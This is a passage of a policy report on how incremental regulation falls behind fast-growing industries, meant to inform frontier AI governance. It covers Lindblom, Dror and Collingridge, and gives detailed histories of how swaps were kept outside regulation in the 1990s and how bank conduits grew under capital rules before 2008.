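# Incremental regulation overtaken by fast innovation: swaps and shadow banking before 2008, social media in the 2010s, and what carries over to frontier AI

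## What incremental regulation is and when it can keep pace

Incremental regulation changes existing policy in small steps, using the results of each step to correct the next. Most regulators work this way most of the time. A financial agency, for example, raises a capital requirement, watches the effects for a few years, then adjusts the requirement or adds a reporting duty. This method suits an industry that changes slowly. But if the agency revises its rules every four years while the market doubles every two, and by the second revision firms are selling different products through companies the agency has never inspected, each revision may come too late even if it improves on the last.

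Regulatory lag is the time between when a risk appears and when a rule addressing it takes effect. Some lag is unavoidable because someone has to notice the risk, work out a response and get it through an agency or legislature. The question is when the lag is short enough for small corrections to add up to adequate oversight. This question now comes up most often about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that develop them. The usual precedents are the financial markets before the 2008 crisis and social media in the 2010s.

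### Lindblom's case for small steps

The classic defence of small steps is political scientist Charles Lindblom's 1959 essay "The Science of 'Muddling Through'". Aguilar Villanueva (1992) collected it in Spanish translation, with the best-known replies, in *La hechura de las políticas*.

Lindblom said that officials compare a handful of policies that differ slightly from the present one, and study only the differences. A city that has no good theory of why teenagers commit crimes can still choose between two court procedures for young offenders, because it can look up what effects similar procedures have had. Lindblom was arguing against the textbook picture of a rational decision, in which an official first settles the goals, then lists every option, traces all the consequences of each and picks the best. Nobody can do this with a complex problem. An official who designs a soil programme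 for farmers cannot foresee how a change in farm incomes will affect migration to the cities, and through it social security and taxes, or how a change in crop prices will affect relations with foreign governments.

On this account, small steps limit error in several ways. Officials have some idea of what the next step will do from earlier steps of the same kind. They do not have to make predictions beyond anyone's knowledge, because nobody expects one step to settle the problem for good. With each new step, they can also test the predictions behind the last one. And they can often fix a mistake faster than if policy changed in large, infrequent jumps.

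Incremental policymaking also makes agreement easier, because people who would never agree on goals may agree on a measure. Lindblom's example was the support in Congress for larger old-age pensions: liberals wanted a stronger federal welfare programme, while conservatives wanted to weaken the unions' demand for private pension plans. He even treated agreement on a policy as the practical test of whether it is good. No single agency has to think of everything either, because where people are free to organise, nearly every interest has a watchdog that will prevent or reverse the damage other agencies do.

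Lindblom admitted that an official may miss an excellent policy because past steps do not lead to it, and that an agency may destroy something valuable before a watchdog can intervene. In a 1979 follow-up essay, he also conceded that competition between interests more or less works on secondary questions but almost disappears on fundamental ones. By then he was also writing about the disproportionate influence of business in politics. These concessions are serious for a fast-growing industry, because his argument depends on quick repairs and on somebody with enough power keeping watch. A new industry may well have lobbyists before its customers have a watchdog.

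### Dror's three conditions

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, replied in 1964. In the reply, which Aguilar Villanueva printed after Lindblom's essays, Dror agreed that Lindblom had described real officials far better than the textbooks did. But he thought small steps an adequate method only when three conditions hold together:

- present policies give broadly satisfactory results, to the officials and to the people affected, so that marginal improvements are enough;
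- the problem stays much the same;
- the means of dealing with it stay much the same.

Dror gave examples of each condition failing. A developing country that wants rapid growth gains little from small adjustments to its colonial rulers' policies. Much of what the New Deal took on in the 1930s was new, so there was no earlier policy to adjust. In military technology, where the means change quickly, step-by-step adjustment leaves an army well prepared for the previous war.

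Growth by itself breaks none of these conditions. If a rule makes each firm hold capital equal to a fixed percentage of its loans, the required capital rises as the loans do, and the regulator can leave the rule alone while the market doubles. Trouble starts when growth brings in new kinds of firm or new kinds of risk, because then the problem has changed. It also starts when inspectors, data and legal powers that were enough for a small market no longer cover a large one. (Dror was thinking mainly of new means that make better policies possible. A regulator whose means shrink relative to its task has the same difficulty from the other side.)

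Dror also attacked the idea that agreement shows a policy is good. In stable conditions, the parties know roughly what a policy will do, so one they all accept is unlikely to be catastrophic. When much is changing, they can all agree to a catastrophic policy out of ignorance. Dror wanted agreement to follow an examination of the consequences, never to replace it. He worried, too, that Lindblom had given administrators a scientific-sounding excuse for inertia.

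Dror's conditions are vague. He gave no measure of "satisfactory" or of how much a problem may change before small steps stop working, so the conditions are much easier to apply after a failure than before one.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose 1967 essay Aguilar Villanueva also included, pointed out that small decisions are usually made within limits set by a larger one. American defence spending jumped from 5 percent of national output in 1950 to 10.3 percent in 1951, with the Korean War, and then moved between 9 and 11.3 percent from 1954 to 1960. The decision that mattered came in 1950, and the later budgets made incremental changes within the range it had set. Likewise, if a legislature has put a whole class of products beyond an agency's reach, as the US Congress did with most privately agreed swaps in 2000, the agency can go on correcting its other rules for years without addressing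 the problem.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Dror allowed that small steps might suit many policy areas in a stable country. Later writers have been more critical. In 2011 Gary Marchant, an American law professor, and several colleagues set out the pacing problem, the claim that technology now changes faster than law and regulation can follow. They argued both that technology is speeding up and that government has become slower, and their examples included genetics, robotics and nanotechnology.

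The hard part of the pacing problem to establish is that law lags further behind technology now than it used to. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, found the same complaint about railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation and the Internet. Lawyers had two treatises on American railway law by 1858. The gap could still be an old one that is getting wider, but the complaint alone cannot show this, because people also made it when technology moved much more slowly.

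David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in 1980. Early in a technology's life, control would be easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are clear, control has become expensive and slow. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the harms are hard to know early because a young technology is still changing, and its effects show only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic life. Those same processes make the technology hard to remove.

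A faster legislature would shorten the lag that Marchant and his colleagues had in mind, but it would do little about Collingridge's dilemma, which people often confuse with that lag. Legislators who acted early would still know too little about the technology's effects.

The dilemma also threatens the most attractive part of Lindblom's case, that small steps let policymakers correct mistakes quickly. *Assessing incrementalism*, a review of how the theory has held up, lists as one founding assumption that policymakers can remedy and reverse their incremental decisions. Theories of path dependency, which hold that early choices make it harder to change course later, have cast doubt on that assumption.

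Collingridge wanted societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies that tolerate error, and to manage entrenchment before it sets in, as Genus and Stirling recount in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. For the most part, he did not call for governments to restrict a new technology until its makers proved it safe. A system of many small units, for example, leaves more room to change course than one that depends on a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling complain that people constantly cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his argument. The neglected remedies matter for incremental regulation because they keep later correction easy, so a regulator who learns late can still act. *Muddling Through*, a University of Utah teaching page on Lindblom, similarly advises policymakers to keep future options open and to build measures of success and fixed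 points for review into a programme from the start.

### Four ways of falling behind

"The law has fallen behind" can describe at least four situations, and they need different repairs.

The regulator may have no authority. Every agency works inside a regulatory perimeter, the legal limit on which firms, products or activities it may oversee. It cannot correct the rules for anything outside that perimeter unless a legislature moves it.

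A regulator may also have authority but not use it because it lacks money, staff, conviction or political backing. In that case a new statute may add very little, since the agency could have acted under the old one.

In other cases the agency enforces its rules, but they were written for an outdated form of the activity. A rule for institutions that take deposits does not cover a company that raises the same kind of short-term money by other means. This can happen by accident or on purpose. Deliberately restructuring an activity so that it falls under lighter rules, while its economic substance stays the same, is called regulatory arbitrage.

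Finally, the regulator may have a well-aimed rule but lack the information to apply it. A limit on risk-taking means little if nobody outside the firm can measure the risk. Missing information is especially damaging to incremental regulation, because officials need to see what each step did in order to choose the next.

These failures reinforce each other. An agency with no authority over a market usually cannot demand data from it, and without data the agency struggles to persuade a legislature that it needs the authority.

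Bennett Moses divides the subject differently, into four kinds of problem in the law itself: the need for special new laws, uncertainty about how existing rules apply, rules that cover too much or too little, and rules whose original justification has gone. Her classification is useful for someone drafting a statute, but it has no obvious place for an agency that has adequate powers and doesn't use them.

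### When the lag is a choice

One objection to saying that law lags behind technology is that it makes technology sound like an outside force, moving at its own speed while governments run after it. Bennett Moses warns that the image of a race implies that law and technology each have a measurable position on a track. In fact, legislators and officials make decisions, including decisions to wait, and so do companies and their investors. Collingridge thought that society, as well as engineers, should choose which innovations to pursue.

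The objection applies more strongly to some industries than to others. Bennett Moses notes that the people who built railways or developed in vitro fertilisation were not trying to get round the law, whereas a lawyer who devises a tax loophole sets out to defeat the purpose of the tax rules. Some financial products are more like the loophole, and in those cases the industry is partly responsible for the lag.

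One way to tell whether a regulatory lag was chosen or unavoidable is to check whether anyone proposed a rule at the time. If officials proposed one and people with the power to adopt it refused, the speed of the technology is a poor explanation for the lag. If nobody had noticed the risk or could measure it, speed and ignorance explain more. Many decisions fall in between. Legislators may choose to wait because the evidence is thin, which Collingridge's dilemma makes easier to understand. Waiting may even be right, depending on what they knew at the time, since an early rule can stifle a useful product to prevent a harm that would never have come.

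### The cases, and what they can prove

Swaps are contracts to exchange payments that depend on a price, a rate or an event. Before 2008, banks and their clients agreed most of them privately, largely out of regulators' sight. In shadow banking, firms fund long-term assets with short-term borrowing, as banks do, but outside bank regulation and deposit insurance. It grew very large before the 2008 crisis. Social media companies spread across the world in the 2010s under legal immunity, negotiated settlements with agencies and voluntary codes. Electronic share trading is a partial contrast, because regulators corrected some of their rules much faster than in the other cases after the "flash crash" of May 2010. In that crash, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

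This report examines swaps, shadow banking and social media because regulation of them is widely thought to have failed. Without examples of incremental regulation that worked, these three cases cannot show how often it fails or that something they have in common caused the failures. For example, the industry may have lobbied hard against new rules in each case, but industries that were regulated successfully may have lobbied just as hard.

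Failures are still informative, because one clear example refutes the claim that small corrections always catch up eventually. A detailed history can also show the order of events, who held which powers, what those people knew and proposed, and who stopped them. Electronic trading slightly offsets the lack of successes among the cases, but it is only one case and was also chosen because of its outcome.

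A history that starts from disasters also makes early warnings look more reliable than they were. The officials who warned about swaps are famous because a crisis followed. Other people have warned about products that went on to do no great harm, but their warnings are much harder to find.

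## How swaps were kept outside regulation, 1993 to 2000

In 1989 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures exchanges, said it would not regulate most swaps. By the end of 2000 Congress had removed its authority over nearly all of them. Most of the steps in between addressed real legal concerns, and the officials who took them publicly explained what they were doing and why.

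### How a swap works

Suppose a company has borrowed $10 million at an interest rate that moves with the market. It fears that rates will rise, so it signs an interest-rate swap with a bank. Each year the company will pay the bank 5 percent of $10 million, and the bank will pay the company the market rate on the same sum. If the market rate goes to 7 percent, the company owes its lender $700,000 but receives a net $200,000 from the bank, so its cost is $500,000. If the rate falls to 3 percent, the company owes its lender $300,000 and the bank a net $200,000, which again comes to $500,000.

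The $10 million, called the notional amount, never changes hands, so market value is a better measure of what either side could lose. If rates settled at 7 percent with three years left on the swap, the company's right to receive $200,000 a year would have a market value of about $525,000, or roughly 5 percent of the notional amount.

In a credit default swap, one side pays the other for protection against a borrower's default. An investor who holds $10 million of a company's bonds might pay a dealer 1 percent, or $100,000, a year for five years. If the company doesn't default in that time, the dealer keeps the $500,000. If it defaults right away and its bonds fall to 40 cents on the dollar, the dealer owes $6 million. The contract works much like insurance, except that the buyer doesn't have to own the bonds and the seller doesn't have to hold reserves as an insurer must. Dealers were still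 developing these contracts in the 1990s, and the market that officials argued about in 1998 was almost entirely swaps and options on interest rates and currencies.

### Why it mattered whether a swap was a future

A future is a standardised contract to buy or sell something later at a price fixed today. It trades on an exchange, whose clearing house stands between buyer and seller and covers the loss if one of them defaults. Swaps can do the same job. Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC from 1996 to 1999, told the Senate in *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* (1998) that the company with the floating-rate loan could fix its costs just as well by selling a series of interest-rate futures. A swap lets the parties choose their own dates and amounts, but each then bears the risk that the other will not pay.

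Under the Commodity Exchange Act, futures had to trade on an exchange regulated by the CFTC. Congress wrote the original law for grain, then widened it in 1974 to cover futures on almost anything. In the 1980s a private swap market grew up outside these exchanges. If a court had ruled that a swap was a future, the swap would have been illegal, and the losing side might have been able to avoid paying what it owed. In *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, a briefing for Congress, Jickling (2003) thought that a plain reading of the law did cover swaps, and that an adverse ruling could have voided contracts worth trillions of dollars.

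Swaps on individual shares and corporate bonds faced a greater legal risk. A 1982 agreement between the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress wrote into law, banned futures on single securities, and the CFTC could not waive the ban. If swaps were futures, a credit default swap on one company's bonds might be illegal.

Nobody supervised the swaps market as a whole. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (Jickling 2003) attributes this partly to the fact that the main dealers were banks and securities firms, not the futures brokers whom the CFTC registered. Bank regulators were relaxed about swaps, perhaps because swaps brought in income after some disastrous years of lending. Securities firms tended to put their swaps in affiliates over which the SEC had very little authority.

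### The exemptions of 1989 and 1993

The CFTC's policy statement of July 1989 gave a safe harbour to swaps that did not resemble futures. The parties had to tailor the terms individually and use the swap in their line of business. They could not market it to the public, use a clearing house, or cancel one contract against another as traders do on an exchange.

A policy statement could not make an illegal futures contract legal, so in 1992 Congress gave the CFTC power to exempt contracts from most of the Commodity Exchange Act. Congress did not decide whether swaps were futures. The CFTC used the power to exempt swaps in January 1993 and backdated the exemption to October 1974, which protected existing contracts. The exemption covered swaps between banks, insurers, governments, companies with more than $10 million in assets and other "eligible" parties, including some smaller businesses. The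 parties had to take each other's creditworthiness into account, and the swaps could not be both standardised and interchangeable, or be traded on an exchange-like facility.

The CFTC's rules against fraud and manipulation still applied, and the agency could investigate whether traders met the conditions and change the conditions themselves. The members of Congress who settled the 1992 text expected it to respond as the market developed. The agency studied the market in 1993 and concluded that regulation needed no fundamental change. So far this was incremental regulation much as Lindblom described it, a small step that could be corrected later.

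### The losses of 1994

In May 1994 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, warned that the sudden failure of one large swap dealer could spread losses to the others, including banks with insured deposits. It recommended that Congress put the unregulated affiliates of securities firms and insurers under federal supervision, but Congress did not do so.

Large losses became public in 1994. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, lost more than $100 million on swaps from Bankers Trust that magnified the effect of rising interest rates. In December, Orange County in California went bankrupt after its treasurer borrowed heavily to bet that rates would stay low. Much of the county's loss came from ordinary borrowing and from bonds with derivatives built into them, though people often cite it as a swaps disaster. The CFTC could not have prevented most of the loss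 by regulating swaps.

By 1997 the GAO had counted 360 substantial losses by users of derivatives, 58 percent of which reportedly involved concerns about how dealers had sold the products. The losses were evidence of a problem with sales, but much weaker evidence of the danger the GAO had described in 1994, since none of them brought down a major dealer.

### Born's questions

On 7 May 1998 the CFTC issued a "concept release", which asks for comment before an agency proposes any rule. *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) gave the agency's reasons for reviewing its regulation of swaps. In the two and a half years to June 1997, the notional amount of the main interest-rate and currency contracts had grown by 154 percent to $28.7 trillion, with a market value of perhaps $860 billion. Less experienced users had entered the market. Some swaps had become standard products, and firms wanted to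 build clearing houses and trading systems that the 1993 exemption did not allow.

The agency asked how the market had changed and who should be able to use it. It asked whether dealers should have to register, hold capital, keep records or report their trades, and whether an industry body or another regulator could enforce any of these requirements instead. It also asked whether the exemption was too narrow and whether swaps should be allowed to use clearing houses.

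The CFTC's concept release did not propose a rule. The existing exemptions stayed in force, any new restriction would need another round of public comment, and none would apply to contracts already signed. But the release's questions about capital and reporting showed that the CFTC was at least considering oversight of dealers it had left alone for a decade. Born told the House that the commission had formed no views, "tentative or otherwise", but dealers understandably did not find this very reassuring.

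The other three members of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets publicly opposed Born on the day she published her questions. They were Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan and SEC chair Arthur Levitt. In *Joint Statement*, Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt (1998) expressed "grave concerns" and questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction. In June they asked Congress to stop the CFTC from making new rules on swaps while the Working Group studied the market.

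### The opponents' case

The opponents based their argument about legal certainty on defects in the law. Lawrence Summers, then Rubin's deputy, pointed out in *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry* that the CFTC could regulate swaps only if they were futures, in which case those on single securities might be unenforceable. He said that regulators and dealers had let the market grow for ten years without settling whether swaps were futures, and that the CFTC had upset this fragile understanding merely by discussing new conditions. The SEC's commissioners added in *Regulation of the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market and Hybrid Instruments* (1998) that Congress had given the CFTC the power to exempt, not to regulate. The OCC (1998), which supervises national banks, told the House that the CFTC's release "invites uncertainty".

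The worry was reasonable, but the uncertainty came from statutes of 1974 and 1982 and would have existed even if Born had said nothing. The Working Group had also changed its position. In 1994 it had assured Congress that the CFTC could always reconsider its exemptions and add conditions if swaps needed them. Congress could also have made swaps enforceable without ending oversight. A short law could have stopped anyone from escaping a swap, including one on a single security, by arguing that it was an illegal future, while leaving the CFTC's other powers unchanged. This would not have calmed dealers who disliked the prospect of new rules, but their objection was to regulation, not to uncertainty about whether contracts were valid.

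The opponents also thought that the parties to a swap could protect themselves. In *The regulation of OTC derivatives* (1998), Fed chairman Greenspan told the House that a law written for grain suited swaps badly, because a speculator can corner the wheat left at the end of a season but not the supply of dollars or government bonds. Users of swaps insisted on dealers with strong credit ratings, limited what any one party could owe them and took collateral. Clients could sue a dealer that cheated them, and the dealer could lose its reputation.

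This argument held up fairly well for fraud and manipulation. Bankers Trust's clients did sue, and the CFTC used the fraud powers it had kept in 1993 to take action against one of the bank's affiliates. Merrill Lynch paid Orange County $400 million. The 360 known large losses do not suggest widespread harm, given that more than 600,000 contracts were open at the end of 1996, although the count leaves out any losses that users kept quiet. But the GAO was also concerned that a dealer's failure would hurt people who had never signed a swap. The sophistication of the signatories did little to answer that concern, because a careful buyer protects only itself. Summers gave two reasons for regulating a financial market, to protect small investors and to prevent manipulation. He did not include the stability of the system, although he acknowledged elsewhere in his testimony that people had asked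 whether derivatives could make a market crash worse. Born replied that Congress had amended the futures law many times since it was a law about grain markets, and that it now also served to contain risks to the financial system.

The evidence that business would move to London was thinner. Summers told the Senate that some derivatives business was already going abroad. He mentioned a software company that had reportedly chosen Britain, dealers pulling back from customised products for agricultural firms, and large companies postponing deals in their own shares. He also argued that small differences in national rules had sometimes moved a whole market for good, as when trading in dollar deposits developed in London in the 1960s. Still, a swap is a contract between two offices, so firms could have signed it elsewhere.

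Still, his examples were anecdotes from people with an interest in the outcome. According to Born, officials from the Treasury, the Fed and the SEC could not give the House any evidence that the release had disrupted the market. Worldwide volume grew by 11 percent between June and December 1998, according to figures published the next year, although a world total cannot show whether trades had left New York. Greenspan's own example was an electronic system for trading interest-rate contracts, which its owners might keep out of the United States because of existing futures law. Born had asked whether to relax some of that law's restrictions. The London Clearing House had applied to the CFTC for permission to clear swaps for American users, and Born warned that a ban on new rules might stop the agency from granting it.

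Greenspan relied most on market discipline. He believed that safety had always come mainly from private traders who knew their counterparties, with government only as a backup. He acknowledged that no widespread fall in prices had tested the traders' skills since 1994, and that losses would "mushroom" in the next serious downturn. He still expected the market to survive, because supervisors already examined the banks that dealt in swaps and dealers watched each other.

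Summers insisted that anyone who wanted more regulation had to show a need for it. That rule is fair if the regulator can collect evidence. But when the CFTC asked the market for information to find out whether more regulation was needed, its opponents treated the request itself as the threat.

### LTCM and the standstill

Born objected that the proposed law would restrict only one agency. The SEC and the Treasury's own Office of Thrift Supervision had each proposed new derivatives rules and could proceed, while the CFTC might be unable to act in an emergency or even pursue fraud in exempt swaps. She also noted that in March 1998 Rubin had declined a GAO request for a smaller study of sales practices, saying the Working Group had no budget of its own. In late July she agreed to propose no new swaps rules before Congress returned the following year.

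The test Greenspan had described came within two months, when Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly collapsed. LTCM was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund for wealthy investors, and two of its partners had won the Nobel prize in economics. At the end of August 1998 it held about $125 billion of assets, nearly all bought with borrowed money, and swaps with a notional amount of more than $750 billion. It had bet that the prices of similar securities would move closer together, but after Russia defaulted on part of its debt in August, investors rushed into the safest bonds and the prices moved further apart. LTCM lost most of its capital in a few weeks. On 23 September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York gathered the fund's main creditors, and 14 banks and securities firms put in $3.6 billion to prevent a sudden collapse.

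LTCM's lenders and trading partners were the professionals whose judgement was supposed to keep the market safe. They had taken collateral, but few of them knew how much the fund had borrowed from the others. The Working Group itself concluded in April 1999 that these creditors had done too little to restrain the fund. Greenspan's side could answer that the creditors had paid for the rescue themselves, with no public money, and that the swap market went on working. It's far from certain that the CFTC would have had rules in place in time to reveal the fund's positions, even without opposition. But LTCM was strong evidence that each party can watch its own contracts carefully without anyone seeing the total exposure.

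Congress responded in two ways. On 30 September the chairmen of the two agriculture committees that oversaw the CFTC asked the Working Group for a study of the market. One of them, Richard Lugar, later told a Senate hearing that the request followed the Russian default and the near-collapse of LTCM. He also mentioned the possibility that the CFTC would regulate swaps on its own. In October, a month after the rescue, Congress passed the standstill that the Treasury, the Fed and the SEC had asked for. It limited the CFTC's power to make rules on swaps until 30 March 1999 and kept the contracts' legal status unchanged.

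### The 1999 report

Born left the CFTC in mid-1999, and her successor, William Rainer, signed the Working Group's report that November. The four agencies agreed on every recommendation, which was unusual given their history. Two weeks before the report, Williams (1999) wrote in an internal White House memo, *PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives*, that they had "resolved or smoothed over" nearly all their differences.

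In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), the Working Group found "no compelling evidence" of problems with privately negotiated swaps that called for regulation under the Act. It recommended that Congress exclude financial swaps between sophisticated parties entirely from the Act. It also recommended a rule that nobody could escape a swap merely because the swap had failed to meet the terms of an exemption. That rule alone would have addressed much of the worry about enforceability, but the group proposed it together with the exclusion.

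Some of the advice was sensible. The Working Group wanted to allow clearing houses for swaps, which stop one firm's failure from spreading, and to regulate them because they concentrate risk. It also wanted to keep metals, energy and other commodities with limited supply under the CFTC, since traders had tried to corner some of those markets.

The Working Group still relied mainly on private discipline to restrain the dealers themselves. After LTCM, it asked for more power to collect information about the unregulated affiliates of securities firms. Greenspan declined to endorse even this, though he deferred to the agencies responsible. The Working Group proposed nothing for dealers that belonged to insurers or energy companies. These dealers were few and had a small share of the market, and in 1998 the 25 largest dealers in the world were all banks, securities firms or their affiliates. But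 the omission left an insurer's dealer free to build up very large positions later, as AIG's did.

The Working Group gave a similar reason for not regulating new electronic trading systems. The systems were only beginning to appear, and rules written in advance might not suit what they became, which is the difficulty Collingridge described. The members promised to keep watching the systems and to ask for regulation if problems emerged. But once Congress had excluded swaps from the Act, any correction would need a new statute, whereas under the 1993 exemption the CFTC could have changed a rule.

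### What the 2000 Act took away

The Commodity Futures Modernization Act became law on 21 December 2000. Three House committees had worked on an earlier version, which the House passed in October, but the Senate never voted on its own version. Negotiators introduced the final text on 14 December. Congress then folded it into a large spending bill, so members had little time to study it and could not vote on it separately.

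The central provision of U.S. Congress' *HR 5660* exempted financial contracts between eligible parties from all but a few provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act if they did not trade them on a trading facility. HR 5660 also exempted swaps on energy and metals from most regulation, against the Working Group's unanimous advice. It permitted clearing houses and placed them under a regulator, but did not require anyone to use them. According to Jickling, neither clearing houses nor exchanges had replaced private dealing to any great extent two years later.

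Congress also protected these swaps from state laws against gambling and "bucket shops", businesses that took bets on prices without buying or selling anything. This again addressed a real worry, because a swap settled in cash on the movement of a price can look a lot like a bet, and a state court might have refused to enforce it. The 1992 law had already protected exempt swaps from such rulings, but only if they met conditions that the CFTC could revise. The new protection did not depend on those conditions. Federal pre-emption has since become an issue for state AI laws too.

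The SEC's powers shrank too. It could still pursue fraud in swaps linked to securities, but a clause that survives in the U.S. Code's *Section 77b-1 Swap agreements* stopped it from imposing "reporting or recordkeeping requirements" on them as a precaution against fraud. Those records would have helped the agency find fraud.

In 1993 the CFTC could examine a swap to check whether the parties met its conditions, and it could also have required them to report. After 2000 it could do neither for a private financial swap between eligible parties. Bank supervisors still examined the swaps of the banks they oversaw, but no American agency could require information on the whole market. Until 1998 the CFTC had mostly chosen not to use its authority, and when it considered using more of it, Congress first suspended and then removed that authority. The delay was therefore largely deliberate. Officials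 had identified the risk from a dealer's failure by 1994 and had seen a close call in 1998.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, continued to publish the total size of the worldwide market for privately traded derivatives, based on surveys of large dealers. Gross market value is the cost of replacing every open contract at current prices.

| Date | Notional amount | Gross market value |
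|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | $72 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| December 1998 | $80 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| December 2000 | $95 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| June 2008 | about $670 trillion | about $20 trillion |

The market grew roughly eightfold or ninefold in ten years by both measures, so the growth was not just an effect of counting notional amounts. The mix also changed, as credit default swaps, which the bank had not listed separately at the end of 1998, reached a notional amount of about $57 trillion in June 2008. These totals were public, but they did not show which firms had sold the protection or whether those firms could pay.

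## How bank-like lending grew outside bank rules before 2008

Congress put most swaps out of regulators' reach with a single statute, but it passed no equivalent law for shadow banking. Bank regulators kept their powers over banks and continued to adjust their rules, while more and more lending moved to places where those rules required little or no capital.

### Why borrowing short invites runs

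A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends the money out for years. This is called maturity transformation. It lets savers get at their cash and borrowers get long loans, and the bank usually earns more on the loans than it pays on the deposits. The arrangement works as long as only a few depositors want their money back at once.

Suppose a bank has made $100 of five-year loans, using $92 of deposits and $8 of its owners' money. The loans are sound, but would sell for only $85 at a week's notice. If every depositor asks for their money this week, the bank can pay only $85 of the $92 it owes, and the last in line lose a total of $7. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw therefore has good reason to withdraw first, even if she thinks the loans are sound.

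Deposit insurance removes depositors' reason to rush to withdraw their money. A central bank can lend the bank cash against its loans, so the bank doesn't have to sell them for $85. The owners' $8 is the bank's capital, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Capital rules set a minimum for it, partly because of the other two protections. Insured depositors, for instance, have little reason to watch what a bank does with their money.

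Shadow banks ran the same risk without insured deposits and usually without access to central-bank loans. *Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2010), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimates that their assets grew from almost nothing in 1980 to between $15 trillion and $20 trillion by 2008. Such totals depend on what is included and can count the same money twice as it passes along a chain of lenders. In July 2007, four large parts of the system totaled about $5.2 trillion, including $2.5 trillion that securities dealers had borrowed against collateral and $1.3 trillion in vehicles known as conduits.

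### Inside a conduit

A conduit is a company that exists only to buy and hold financial assets, and a bank or other sponsor manages it. At the start of 2007, the largest bank-sponsored conduit was Grampian Funding, which the British bank HBOS had set up. Grampian owed investors $37.9 billion. It held mainly American securities with the top credit rating, AAA, and home mortgages made up the largest share.

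*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) studied the 938 conduits that the rating agency Moody's covered between 2001 and 2009. A typical conduit bought assets with three to five years to run. It paid for them by selling commercial paper, a short-term IOU that usually fell due within 30 days, and then sold new paper to pay off the old. The main buyers were money market funds, which invest savers' cash in short-term debt and could legally buy only highly rated paper.

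A cautious fund would lend to a company with almost no money of its own because a bank backed the company. HBOS supported the conduit Grampian with a "liquidity guarantee". Under such a guarantee, the bank pays off maturing paper at face value if the conduit can't sell enough new paper. It doesn't have to pay if the conduit's assets are in default, so regulators treated the guarantee as cover for a temporary cash shortage, not for bad loans.

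In practice the bank's guarantee covered bad loans too. Sponsors defined default by slow-moving measures, such as a downgrade to below investment grade or a rise in late payments past a set level. But half of all outstanding commercial paper fell due within 28 days, so an investor who read bad news about American mortgages could stop buying, and the bank would have to repay her long before the assets met the definition of default.

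HBOS therefore kept most of the risk of assets it didn't have to hold capital against. Across all its conduits, it had sponsored $43.9 billion of paper, about as much as its core capital.

### The capital arithmetic

The international rules of 1988 required banks to hold capital equal to 8 percent of their assets, after weighting the assets for risk. An ordinary business loan counted in full, so $100 of such loans required $8 of capital. By 2004 American regulators counted AAA-rated securities at 20 percent of their value, so $100 of those securities required $1.60.

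For a guarantee, regulators first multiplied the amount by a "conversion factor" to turn it into the equivalent of a loan. Until 2004 the American factor for liquidity guarantees of a year or less was zero. In July 2004 the four federal bank regulators raised it to 10 percent, so a guarantee on $100 of business loans counted as a $10 loan and needed 80 cents of capital.

| Capital needed for $100 of assets | Business loans | AAA securities |
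|---|---|---|
| Bank holds the assets itself | $8.00 | $1.60 |
| Short-term guarantee before the 2004 rule | $0 | $0 |
| Short-term guarantee as first proposed in 2003 | $1.60 | $0.32 |
| Short-term guarantee under the 2004 rule | $0.80 | $0.16 |

The regulators had acted because of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after hiding its debts in vehicles built much like conduits. In 2003 the board that sets American accounting standards told companies to bring many such vehicles onto their own books. Under the existing capital rules, banks would have needed the full $8 of capital for every $100 of assets in those vehicles.

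The regulators let banks leave the conduits' assets out of their risk-based capital calculations, at first temporarily and then permanently. The OCC's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), which the four agencies issued jointly, explains that a sponsor's risk was limited because it usually came only from the guarantees and other support the bank had promised. But the agencies acknowledged that even a short-term guarantee exposed a bank to credit risk, which their existing rules did not adequately reflect.

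The agencies had proposed a factor of 20 percent. Seven commenters thought this was too high, and six of them suggested 5 to 10 percent, given how little banks had lost on such guarantees. One warned that American banks would be at a disadvantage against foreign ones. The agencies largely agreed and settled on 10 percent.

This was a small step of the kind Lindblom recommended, since the agencies changed one number based on past results and consulted the people affected. But those results came from years without a run on conduits, so they showed very little about what the guarantees would cost in a run. The agencies received 13 comment letters, all of which supported leaving the conduits' assets out. None came from a watchdog for taxpayers or for the banks' other creditors.

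The 2004 rule was stricter than what came before, since it raised the charge on business loans from nothing to 80 cents, but looser than the $8 charge that would have applied without it.

The agencies did refuse to exempt conduits from a second, cruder test, which compared a bank's capital with all the assets on its books. Banks found a way around this too. The new accounting standard put a vehicle on the books of whoever stood to bear most of its expected losses, so banks sold outside investors a note that took those losses first. Because highly rated assets had rarely defaulted, the expected losses were tiny, and notes worth about 0.1 percent of a conduit's assets were enough. Citibank restructured conduits with $93 billion of paper and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its books, though it was still exposed to any large loss.

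Acharya and colleagues make a good case that banks ran conduits largely to save capital. The market stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review put the favourable treatment in doubt. After the 2004 rule, paper with liquidity guarantees from commercial banks grew from $500 billion to $900 billion in under three years. The timing alone proves little, because American mortgage lending was booming too. It is more telling that banks with less equity for their size sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees, but no more paper with "credit guarantees", which covered nearly the same risks and saved no capital. Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduits, and their banks sponsored none. (Two countries are a small sample, and their banks may have differed in other ways.)

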